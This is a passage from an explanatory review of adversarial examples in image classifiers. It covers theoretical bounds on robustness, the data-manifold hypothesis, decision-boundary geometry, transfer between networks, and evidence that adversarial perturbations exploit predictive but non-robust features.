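Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, dropped the requirement of an initial mistake by counting any change in the classifier's answer. They assumed that a generator produces the data. This is a function that turns a list z of d independent Gaussian numbers into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. They also assumed that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t changes the picture by at most L times t, for some constant L. If no class makes up more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

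> 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²).

Suppose each picture is generated from a Gaussian vector z of dimension d, and a step in z changes the picture by at most L times the length of the step. A change of size η = 2L is then enough to alter the class of 83% of pictures. The classes divide the space of z, and by the isoperimetric inequality most points in it are close to a border, so a short step in z can cross the border while changing the picture only slightly. If pictures are rescaled to be on average as long as z, a typical picture has length about √d. For example, if L is 1 and d is 10,000, a change of 2 is enough for 83% of pictures, whose typical length is 100.

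A similar argument applies to transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures and no class is too large, then for at least 83% − 2δ of the pictures, a single perturbation of length 2L changes both classifiers' answers.

This theorem doesn't require an image's true label to stay the same when the image changes. A perfect classifier would change its answer only when the true label changed. The theorem also applies to human vision, so if a smooth generator with a large d produced natural images, tiny changes would alter what people see in most of them. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth, high-dimensional generator can be a correct model of natural images.

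Shafahi and colleagues assumed less about where the pictures come from. Their pictures have n pixel values between 0 and 1, and so lie in a cube with sides of length 1. They required only that each class has a probability density, and that this density never exceeds some number U. If the classifier assigns a class no more than half of the cube, then a random picture from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε with a probability of at least

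> 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the corrected form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give; the original statement has a misprint in the exponent. The proof starts with the set of all pictures that the classifier doesn't assign to the class. This set fills at least half of the cube, so expanding it by ε leaves only a tiny volume of safe pictures. Since the density is at most U, the probability of a safe picture is at most U times that volume.

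The theorem depends almost entirely on U. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1. The bound is then about 85% at the CIFAR-10 benchmark's L2 budget of 0.5 and 99.3% at ε = 1, although opposite corners of the 3,072-dimensional cube are 55 apart. If the class is instead spread evenly over a smaller cube, with each pixel value using only nine tenths of its range, U rises to more than 10¹⁴⁰. The bound, which is a minimum probability, then stays below zero and gives no information until ε reaches about 10, twenty times the benchmark's budget.

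For L∞ attacks the bound is weak even when U is 1, and at the usual budget of 8/255 it is negative. A better proof could not make it strong at this budget, because some classifiers resist the attack on most pictures. One example is a classifier that only checks whether one particular pixel is brighter than mid-grey. On evenly spread pictures, an L∞ attacker with that budget can change its answer only when the pixel is already within 8/255 of mid-grey, which happens about 6% of the time.

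### Data that occupy very little volume

Real data can violate these assumptions badly. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by constructing an error region from the outermost 1% of digits along the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so its errors were far closer to the data than its error rate required. They also placed a flat boundary across a direction in which digits hardly vary, which produced an error region that contained only 0.01% of digits but was on average 0.084 away. On the spheres, the choice of direction makes no difference because all directions are alike.

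*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes several attempts to turn this kind of check into a general method. Researchers estimate how strongly measure concentrates in a dataset, then use that to estimate the best robustness any imperfect classifier could have on it.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They first proved that at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension n. This is because a robust classifier's safe inputs must lie at least ε inside the region for their class, and trimming a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. For example, taking 1% off the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume. Pal and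 colleagues call a class that fits into such a small volume "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is nearly the opposite. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised".

Robustness requires the classes to be separated as well as localised, because localised classes could all occupy the same small volume. Suppose that each class has all but a share δ of its probability in its own small set, and that at most a share γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then give each set's label to every point within ε of that set, choosing any one of the labels where these regions overlap. Its robust error at budget ε is at most δ + γ.

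Pal and colleagues give an example on the sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved a version of their bound. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point P, and its density rises without limit towards P, so it has no finite U and the bound doesn't apply to it. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary around P separates the two classes, and in high dimensions almost all of the second class is very far from that boundary. Distances from P in the first class are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so a perturbation of at most 0.01 can reach the boundary from only about a tenth of that class.

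This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which still hold for data that are spread out. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists for localised and separated classes, but it does not provide a defence because in general it gives no way to find that classifier.

Human vision informally supports the same objection. People sometimes misread a digit, such as a badly written 5 that looks like a 6, but small changes to a clear digit don't seem to fool them. If measure concentrated in the space of digits as strongly as it does on a sphere, those few misread digits would be close to almost every digit. Pal and colleagues take the robustness of human vision as a sign that natural images are localised. This evidence is weaker than a measurement, because attackers can't compute gradients through a human brain as they can through a network, and some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

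### The same pictures at several resolutions

Enlarging a picture raises its dimension but need not make it easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues studied enlarged MNIST digits, in which a block of b by b identical pixels replaces each original pixel. They proved that a perturbation has to be b times as long to fool every classifier, but the digit is also b times as long, so the best possible robustness does not really change. Classifiers with ordinary training still became much easier to fool at the larger sizes, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the training. Adversarially trained classifiers withstood perturbations twice as long each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

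Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same number of dimensions. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute much of this difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which would mean a smaller U. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

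Copying pixels adds dimensions without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this in 2026 by starting from large photographs and shrinking them. They used three datasets: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (images from 10 image generators, where the task is to name the generator). They trained each of four architectures separately with no defence, with adversarial training, and with each of two methods for cleaning the input first. Repeating this at four resolutions for each dataset gave 192 networks.

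To find out whether the classes are localised, they fitted a box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary. The measure λ is

> λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

If λ stays above zero as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, as if each coordinate of a class used 45% of its range at the lower resolution and about 5% at the higher one. The average also rose for the other two datasets, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

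These estimates are rough because the method needs more images than dimensions. At 96 by 96 pixels, that means more than 27,648 images per class, but VegSeed has 300. The researchers made up the difference with flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies. With barely more images than dimensions, some sides of the box will come out too short, so part of the rise in λ may come from the method. Still, the classes would have to be enormously larger than estimated for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to apply.

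A class that fits into a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere, so U grows exponentially with n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put this into the bound and write γ for the mean squared change per pixel value, which equals ε²/n. The probability that an attack exists is then at least

> 1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

For networks of this size, the bound is informative only if πγ is roughly as large as λ. That would require changing a typical pixel value by about half the range from black to white when λ = 0.80, and by nearly all of it when λ = 2.91. In the attacks, γ was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to changes of between a thousandth and a hundredth of the range and puts the bound far below zero.

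The attacks nevertheless became easier. The table gives the mean squared change, in millionths, at which 90% of attacks succeeded against the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution. The L2 length of the perturbation, calculated from that figure, is in brackets.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 (2.9) | 100 (2.2) | 73.6 (3.8) | 43.2 (4.6) |
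| Food-30 | 315 (2.0) | 149 (2.7) | 86.5 (4.1) | 56.6 (5.2) |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 (0.9) | 37.5 (1.4) | 6.48 (1.1) | 3.28 (1.3) |

From the lowest resolution to the highest, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and more than 20 for ResynthDB. The larger pictures were easier to attack in the sense that they needed less change per pixel. But the total length of the perturbation (its L2 norm) was greater at 400 pixels than at 64 in all three datasets, so the larger pictures would seem harder to attack under a fixed L2 budget. Change per pixel is the better guide to what a viewer would notice. It also gives a fairer comparison with the enlarged digits, because the theoretical limit on change per pixel stays constant for them.

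An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has to change the picture more than one who will accept any wrong answer. Averaged over the target classes, the mean squared change was about 3.5 to 3.8 times as large at 64 pixels. At 400 pixels, the ratio was lower for VegSeed (2.3) and Food-30 (2.6) but higher for ResynthDB (3.9). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the relative extra change vanishes as the dimension grows, but their proof also assumes a bounded density, so it can't explain these results either.

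A bound below zero is consistent with both possibilities. The classes may be so well separated that a robust classifier exists but training fails to find it, as with the enlarged digits. Or they may be localised but too close together for any classifier to be robust, which seems most plausible for ResynthDB, where images from different generators can look much alike. Measuring the separation between classes would help decide between the two, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable for real images. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space, the distribution of the images or the networks themselves.

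## Do adversarial inputs lie among the ordinary data or outside it?

Most adversarial inputs probably lie just outside the ordinary data, although the best evidence comes from artificial images. For photographs, nobody can say exactly where the ordinary data end. Classifiers also get some inputs among the ordinary data wrong, but these are harder for attackers to find, and many are images that people also find hard.

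### The data manifold

Setting each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at random almost always produces static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, even if it curves, and moving in the third direction leads off the paper. For handwritten digits, a step along the manifold might thicken or slant a stroke, while a step off it would produce an image that a pen could not make.

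*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) counts the directions needed to explain most of the variance in two datasets. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions explain 90% of the variance and 216 explain 95%. In MNIST, the figures are 86 and 153. These counts are for flat approximations of the data, and a curved manifold could have fewer dimensions.

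The hypothesis could explain the puzzle of 2013. Training and test images both come from the data distribution, so they constrain the classifier only on the manifold and very close to it. A classifier could give absurd answers a tiny distance off the manifold without making any more mistakes on the test set, so good generalisation would not guarantee anything about its answers on the altered images.

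### A boundary that lies almost flat against the data

This shows that a classifier can make mistakes just off the manifold, but it doesn't explain why it would. Tanay and Griffin proposed that the classifier's decision boundary may be tilted so that it lies close to the data and almost parallel to it.

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. In all the data x₂ is 0, while x₁ is between −2 and −1 for cats and between 1 and 2 for dogs. The vertical boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes, and the nearest dog is at distance 1 from it. The tilted boundary x₁ + 100x₂ = 0 crosses the line of data at the same point, so it also classifies every cat and dog correctly. But the dog at (1, 0) is about 0.01 from this boundary. An attacker can move the dog to the boundary by lowering x₂ by 0.01, which brings it no closer to the cats.

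If the data vary slightly in the second direction, tilting the boundary changes some classifications, though often very few. Tanay and Griffin calculated this effect for Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in the first direction and one millionth in the second. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees away from upright changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input.

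For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin attribute extreme tilting to overfitting. A direction in which the data hardly vary may by chance help separate a few difficult training examples, and a classifier that can use large weights will use it. Regularisation limits the tilt, which is consistent with the greater robustness of the heavily regularised linear classifier of 2013. But some tilting is useful, because a direction of low variance can carry real information about the class.

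A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions can be free of adversarial examples if the data don't cause its boundary to tilt. Tanay and Griffin also trained a linear classifier on images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either black or white. It learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning the whole right half grey, which anyone would notice.

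### What training leaves untouched

Overfitting by a linear classifier is a limited explanation, since deep networks are vulnerable even when they do very well on new data. Melamed and colleagues found another cause in the way gradient descent works. They studied networks with one hidden layer of m units, whose output is

> N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x),

where the sign of N(x) gives the class. Training adjusts the weight vectors wᵢ and leaves the numbers uᵢ fixed. The inputs have d dimensions, but all the training data lie in a flat subspace, with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it.

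Each training step changes a weight vector by adding multiples of training inputs. These inputs lie in the subspace, so the part of each weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value throughout training. The dot product of this part with any input in the subspace is zero, so it affects the output only for inputs outside the subspace.

The gradient of the output is the direction in which it rises fastest, and the gradient's length is the rate of that rise. Melamed and colleagues proved that, at any input in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the gradient very probably has a length of at least

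> √(kℓ / 2md),

where k is the number of hidden units active at that input. If the data fill 216 of 3,072 dimensions and half the units are active, this is about 0.48. The output then changes at a rate of about half a unit per unit of distance, whereas an input whose coordinates are each about 1 in size has a length of 55. Training gives the network little reason to make its outputs very large, because it has almost nothing left to correct once every example is safely on the right side.

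A steep gradient does not guarantee a nearby mistake, since the output may level off before the answer changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore also prove that some perpendicular perturbation does change the answer, and that the same direction works for every input in the subspace, reversed for the opposite class. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which in 3,072 dimensions limits the hidden layer to eight units. They attribute this restriction to their proof technique.

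If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Training can start from smaller random weights or add an L2 penalty, which multiplies the leftover part of the weights by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Attackers then needed larger perturbations, whether they could change the input in any direction or only perpendicular to the data. Attacks within the 32 dimensions remained about as easy as before, as the theory predicts.

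The proof does not cover curved manifolds or deeper networks. Real images also vary a little in nearly every direction, so training adjusts most of the weights that the theorem assumes it leaves unchanged.

### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) compare a deep network's decision boundary to a thin sheet of metal that training hammers into shape. In their model, the boundary first moves very close to the data manifold in a fast "clinging" phase. It then develops shallow bulges in a slower "dimpling" phase, so that it passes on the correct side of each training example. Shallow bulges are enough because the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, so a short step in that direction is also enough to cross the boundary.

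This would also explain why adversarial perturbations usually look like noise. An attacker who gets a classifier to label a cat as guacamole (the paper's example) moves the image perpendicular to the manifold, not towards pictures of guacamole, so the perturbation doesn't need to look green.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly when the data lay on a line in a plane or on a plane in three-dimensional space. For a CIFAR-10 network, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further.

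To test the model on real images, they estimated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. The list had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, and they used only two classes each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing each number slightly shows the directions along the estimated manifold near a given image. They then compared an unrestricted attack with one restricted to these directions and one restricted to directions perpendicular to them.

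The perpendicular attack needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than the unrestricted attack, while the attack along the manifold needed far longer ones. On digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack along the manifold also made meaningful changes, such as adding a loop to a 7 to make a 9 and reshaping an aeroplane's wings to resemble a bird's.

However, nearly all directions in these spaces are perpendicular to the manifold, so even a random perturbation would be mostly perpendicular to it. With n pixel values and k directions along the manifold, a random perturbation is about √(n/k) times as long as its component along the manifold. If a network with a flat boundary were equally sensitive in all directions, an attack along the manifold would also have to be about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one. The table compares this benchmark with the measurements of Shamir and colleagues.

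| Dataset | √(n/k), expected by chance | Length of perturbation relative to its part along the manifold | Length of on-manifold attack relative to unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The attacks favoured directions perpendicular to the manifold more than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, the networks were more sensitive along the manifold than chance would predict. The experiment confirms that leaving the manifold is the easier attack, but most of the advantage could come from the number of directions that lead off it.

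The estimated manifold was also only a rough fit to the data. CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from their reconstructions, while a successful unrestricted attack moved an image only about 0.3. The "on-manifold" attacks therefore moved images parallel to an estimated surface that the images did not lie on.

### Known fonts and learned manifolds

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by making a dataset with a known manifold. Their FONTS images show the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They measured an adversarial image's distance from the manifold by keeping its letter and typeface fixed, searching for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that produced the closest match, and calculating the distance to that match.

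The closest match was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. No formula was available for the manifold of EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, so the flat surface through each image and its 50 nearest examples served as a local approximation. The perturbations were again almost perpendicular to it.

A random perturbation would also be almost exactly perpendicular to the manifold in the FONTS test, because the manifold has only six dimensions and the images have 784. Yet random noise of the same length rarely fools a network. Leaving the manifold is therefore not enough to cause a mistake, and the attacker still has to find a direction that does.

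Stutz and colleagues give another reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold. If a well-trained classifier's loss is near zero everywhere on the manifold around an image, moving along the manifold does not change the loss. The gradient of the loss then has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient must start perpendicular to it.

They also looked for mistakes on the manifold. On FONTS, the attack could change only the shift, shear, scale and rotation. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces), they trained a separate image generator for each class, which was meant to keep the true label the same, and the attack changed the generator's input. These attacks were significantly harder, but they succeeded on all the datasets. The altered images look like natural variants, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

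Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount. On FONTS and EMNIST, more data reduced both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks. The pattern was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less faithful. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy on new images, especially on FONTS when training data were scarce.

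They conclude that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization". A test set could contain on-manifold mistakes, and the experiments show that these become rarer as test error falls. But a low test error does not rule them out, since the network in *Adversarial Spheres* made no test errors and still misclassified points on the data manifold.

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) prove that a classifier with two properties has no adversarial examples of either kind, if low-confidence answers do not count as mistakes. First, its output stays the same under any transformation that leaves the data distribution unchanged. On the concentric spheres, for example, a classifier that ignored rotation would need only one training point from each sphere. Second, it reports low confidence far from the training data. Ordinary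 networks often lack this second property and answer confidently there. In Gal and Smith's experiments on synthetic digits whose probability density was known, the adversarial images were off the manifold.

### Sixty-six million curves

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, carried out the most controlled test of the manifold hypothesis. Each image shows a single curve, and the classifier must predict whether the curve crosses itself. In the SineNet version of the dataset, 1,200 random numbers set the heights, frequencies and phases of 300 waves, whose sum traces the curve. A program computes 100 points on the curve, uses them to determine the true label and draws a 60-by-60-pixel image. Because the drawing process is differentiable, an attacker can use gradients to adjust the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels, so every resulting image still belongs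 to the dataset. The program then recomputes the true label, so a changed prediction does not count as a mistake if the attack has changed whether the curve crosses itself.

They trained a standard 34-layer network on 66,355,200 pictures without repeating any. The table gives the accuracy of this network and of one trained on noisy copies of the pictures.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
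| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Ordinary | On the manifold, most effective size | 94.8% |
| With Gaussian noise | Pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 92.84% |

The pixel attack reduced accuracy by about 86 percentage points and the on-manifold attack by about 4, so confining the attack to the manifold cut its effect by more than 90%. The two budgets are not directly comparable, because one limits changes to pixels and the other limits changes to the 1,200 numbers. But the on-manifold attacker could choose from nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest, and none lowered accuracy further. Larger steps more often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. The 94.8% accuracy under the on-manifold attack is still only an upper bound.

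Kindermans and Staats also estimated how far each curve was, in the 1,200 numbers, from one with the opposite true label. Only 6% of all curves were within 0.01875 of such a curve, compared with 53% of those that the network misclassified without any attack. These ordinary mistakes were mostly on curves that were hard to classify, such as those with a crossing that is hard to see. Curves misclassified under the on-manifold attack were also closer to the true border than typical curves. The pixel attack worked on both easy and hard curves, so it produced many mistakes that no person would make.

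Training on noise was a way to thicken the manifold until it included the attacked images. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, far more than the attacker's 0.15, and training on it removed about 92% of the errors under the pixel attack. This is weaker evidence for the manifold hypothesis than the on-manifold attack, because Ford and colleagues had already linked errors on noisy images to mistakes near the original images. If they are right, training on noise should help whether or not the original attacks moved images off a manifold.

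The benefit of noise training also fell as the pictures grew. At 120 by 120 pixels, the ordinary network was more accurate, and the best on-manifold attack reduced its accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. But the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under a pixel attack with the same change per pixel as before. Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to become harder as dimensions are added, because the volume around the manifold grows exponentially.

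### What this implies for photographs

SineNet shows that an accurate network can be fragile just off a manifold and fairly robust on it, but the result could be different for natural images. The SineNet training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's, and every label was correct by construction, whereas an ImageNet photograph may show both a dog and a pile of cherries. When trained on only about 33,000 different pictures, the SineNet network was 89.35% accurate. A photograph classifier with less data relative to the difficulty of its task could make many more mistakes on the manifold.

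In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on real datasets using two approximations of the manifold. They found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues, who needed much longer perturbations along their estimated manifold. Either result could depend on how the researchers approximated the manifold and on what they counted as attacks of equal size. Xiao and colleagues also argue, from an analysis of synthetic data, that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones.

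Attempts to use the hypothesis that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold have not settled whether it is true. Some researchers built detectors that flag inputs of low probability density. Others built defences that move each input back to a learned manifold before classifying it, but attackers defeated prominent defences of this kind. Kindermans and Staats blame the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold rather than the hypothesis, but the same failures could occur if some adversarial inputs were on the manifold.

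In images of handwritten digits, the background pixels are constant, so changing any of them takes the image off the manifold. There is no such test for photographs, because lenses, sensors and compression all leave small irregularities that thicken the manifold, and nobody has measured by how much. An adversarial change of a few brightness steps could be smaller than the ordinary difference between two photographs of the same scene and still form a pattern that no camera would produce.

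## Do adversarial perturbations carry real information about the classes?

Many adversarial perturbations carry real information about the classes. A network trained only on perturbed pictures whose labels look wrong can still classify ordinary pictures correctly, which would be impossible if the perturbations were meaningless. But other perturbations fool a network just as reliably, and a new network learns nothing from them, so useful patterns only partly explain why networks are fooled.

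### Mistakes that networks share

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which would seldom happen if they came only from accidents in the training of one network. Melamed and colleagues, for example, traced adversarial examples to weights that keep their random starting values. If that were the only cause, two networks with different starting values should be vulnerable to different perturbations.

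Szegedy and colleagues tested two MNIST networks of different sizes that both classified every training digit correctly. When they altered these digits to fool the larger network, the smaller one misclassified 20.3% of them. When they altered the digits to fool the smaller network, the larger one misclassified 6.6%. Stronger Gaussian noise caused no errors in either network.

Both networks had learned from the same digits, which could explain the shared mistakes. To test this explanation, the researchers trained each network on only half of the training set. They altered test digits to fool a network trained on one half, then gave the altered digits to two other networks. The table shows how often those two were wrong.

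| Change to the test digits | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, average distortion 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations that fooled the first network rarely fooled the second. They push an image only just across the first network's boundary, so a network whose boundary is slightly farther away still classifies it correctly. Enlarging the same perturbations raised the second network's error to 43%, about sixteen times the error from noise of that size. The two networks were vulnerable to perturbations in similar directions even though they had no training digits in common.

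Networks also tend to agree on the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers: a softmax classifier, which is linear in the pixels, and an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns. Of the digits that fooled the deep network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%. Much of this difference arises because the digits fooled the softmax classifier more often. When both the deep network and the simpler classifier were wrong, they agreed 84.6% of the time for softmax and 54.3% for RBF. Each digit has nine possible wrong answers, so unrelated mistakes spread evenly over them would agree about 11% of the time.

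Averaging many networks does not remove the shared mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks and attacked them with an L∞ budget of 0.25, a visible change. The group misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attacks were designed against the whole group, and 87.9% when they were designed against a single member. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to the roughly linear behaviour that different networks share. This does not explain why networks trained on different data learn similar weights, and the obvious candidate explanation is the data distribution.

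### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that really predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if

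> E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data distribution. It is *robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each input:

> E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition, even with γ = 0.

Suppose each picture has two measurements, shape and texture. Shape averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. Texture averages only 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, but its noise is ten times smaller. After scaling, the two features are equally useful, with ρ = 0.89. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can reduce this value to 0.45 for shape and −3.6 for texture. Shape is therefore robust, while texture now strongly indicates the wrong class.

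The best linear classifier uses both measurements and gets 99.8% of ordinary pictures right. Under attack it gets practically all of them wrong, because the attacker puts nearly all of the allowed change into texture. This is the useful kind of boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described, since texture hardly varies but is informative.

### Filtering the training data

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features, and took the numbers in its last layer before the output as a summary g(x) of each picture x. For every training picture x, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

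> ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂,

where x′ is the adjusted picture. They gave x′ the label of x. The starting picture had nothing to do with that label, so patterns that the robust network ignores should no longer predict it.

They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they made a second set of pictures from an ordinary network's summaries. The table gives accuracy on the original test set, with L2 budgets for the attacks.

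| Training | Clean | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures matched to the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on adjusted pictures produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. The effect was far weaker than that of adversarial training, partly because the adjusted pictures differ from ordinary ones. Against attacks at the smaller budget, the network was 62.49% accurate on adjusted test pictures but about 48% on the originals.

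The result also depends on the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. They found a robust accuracy of 18.9% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original result, but only 12.4% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, which is half the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

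In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, chose a new class for each training picture and perturbed the picture, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network predicted that class. They then replaced the correct label with the new one, so a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a second network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on unperturbed test pictures with correct labels.

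In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always chose the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine groups of animals.

| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, pictures unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random, pictures perturbed to match | 63.3% | 87.9% |
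| Next class, pictures perturbed to match | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The two networks trained on wrong labels were 55% and 44% accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set by other researchers, so the result doesn't depend on one much-used test set.

In the version with random labels, a network could still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but the attack then raises it in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it in every picture labelled "dog", which creates a small correlation in the right direction. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this effect can account for a small amount of accuracy.

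In the next-class version, the second network can't do well by relying on the robust feature. With two classes, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, and its robust feature is −0.9 even after the attack. Anything the network learns from that feature makes it worse on ordinary pictures, so to do well it has to learn mainly from the perturbations.

In the example with shape and texture, a picture labelled "dog" is a picture of a cat whose texture the attacker has raised from about −0.1 to 0.4. The best linear classifier for such pictures counts a cat's shape as evidence for "dog", but it gives texture far more weight because texture is much less noisy. Although every label in its training set was wrong, it gets about 93% of ordinary pictures right.

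The CIFAR-10 network also learned both associations. On ordinary test pictures it gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2%, so the perturbations had more influence than the visible objects. Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. These perturbations should contain few non-robust features. The network trained on the resulting pictures gave the correct class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%.

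This largely resolves the puzzle of 2013, because the same patterns can produce both the accuracy and the vulnerability. New pictures from the data distribution contain the non-robust features, so a network that relies on those features does well on the test set. It fails when an attacker reverses them. The network has learned something true about the distribution, but people don't use it and would not notice its reversal.

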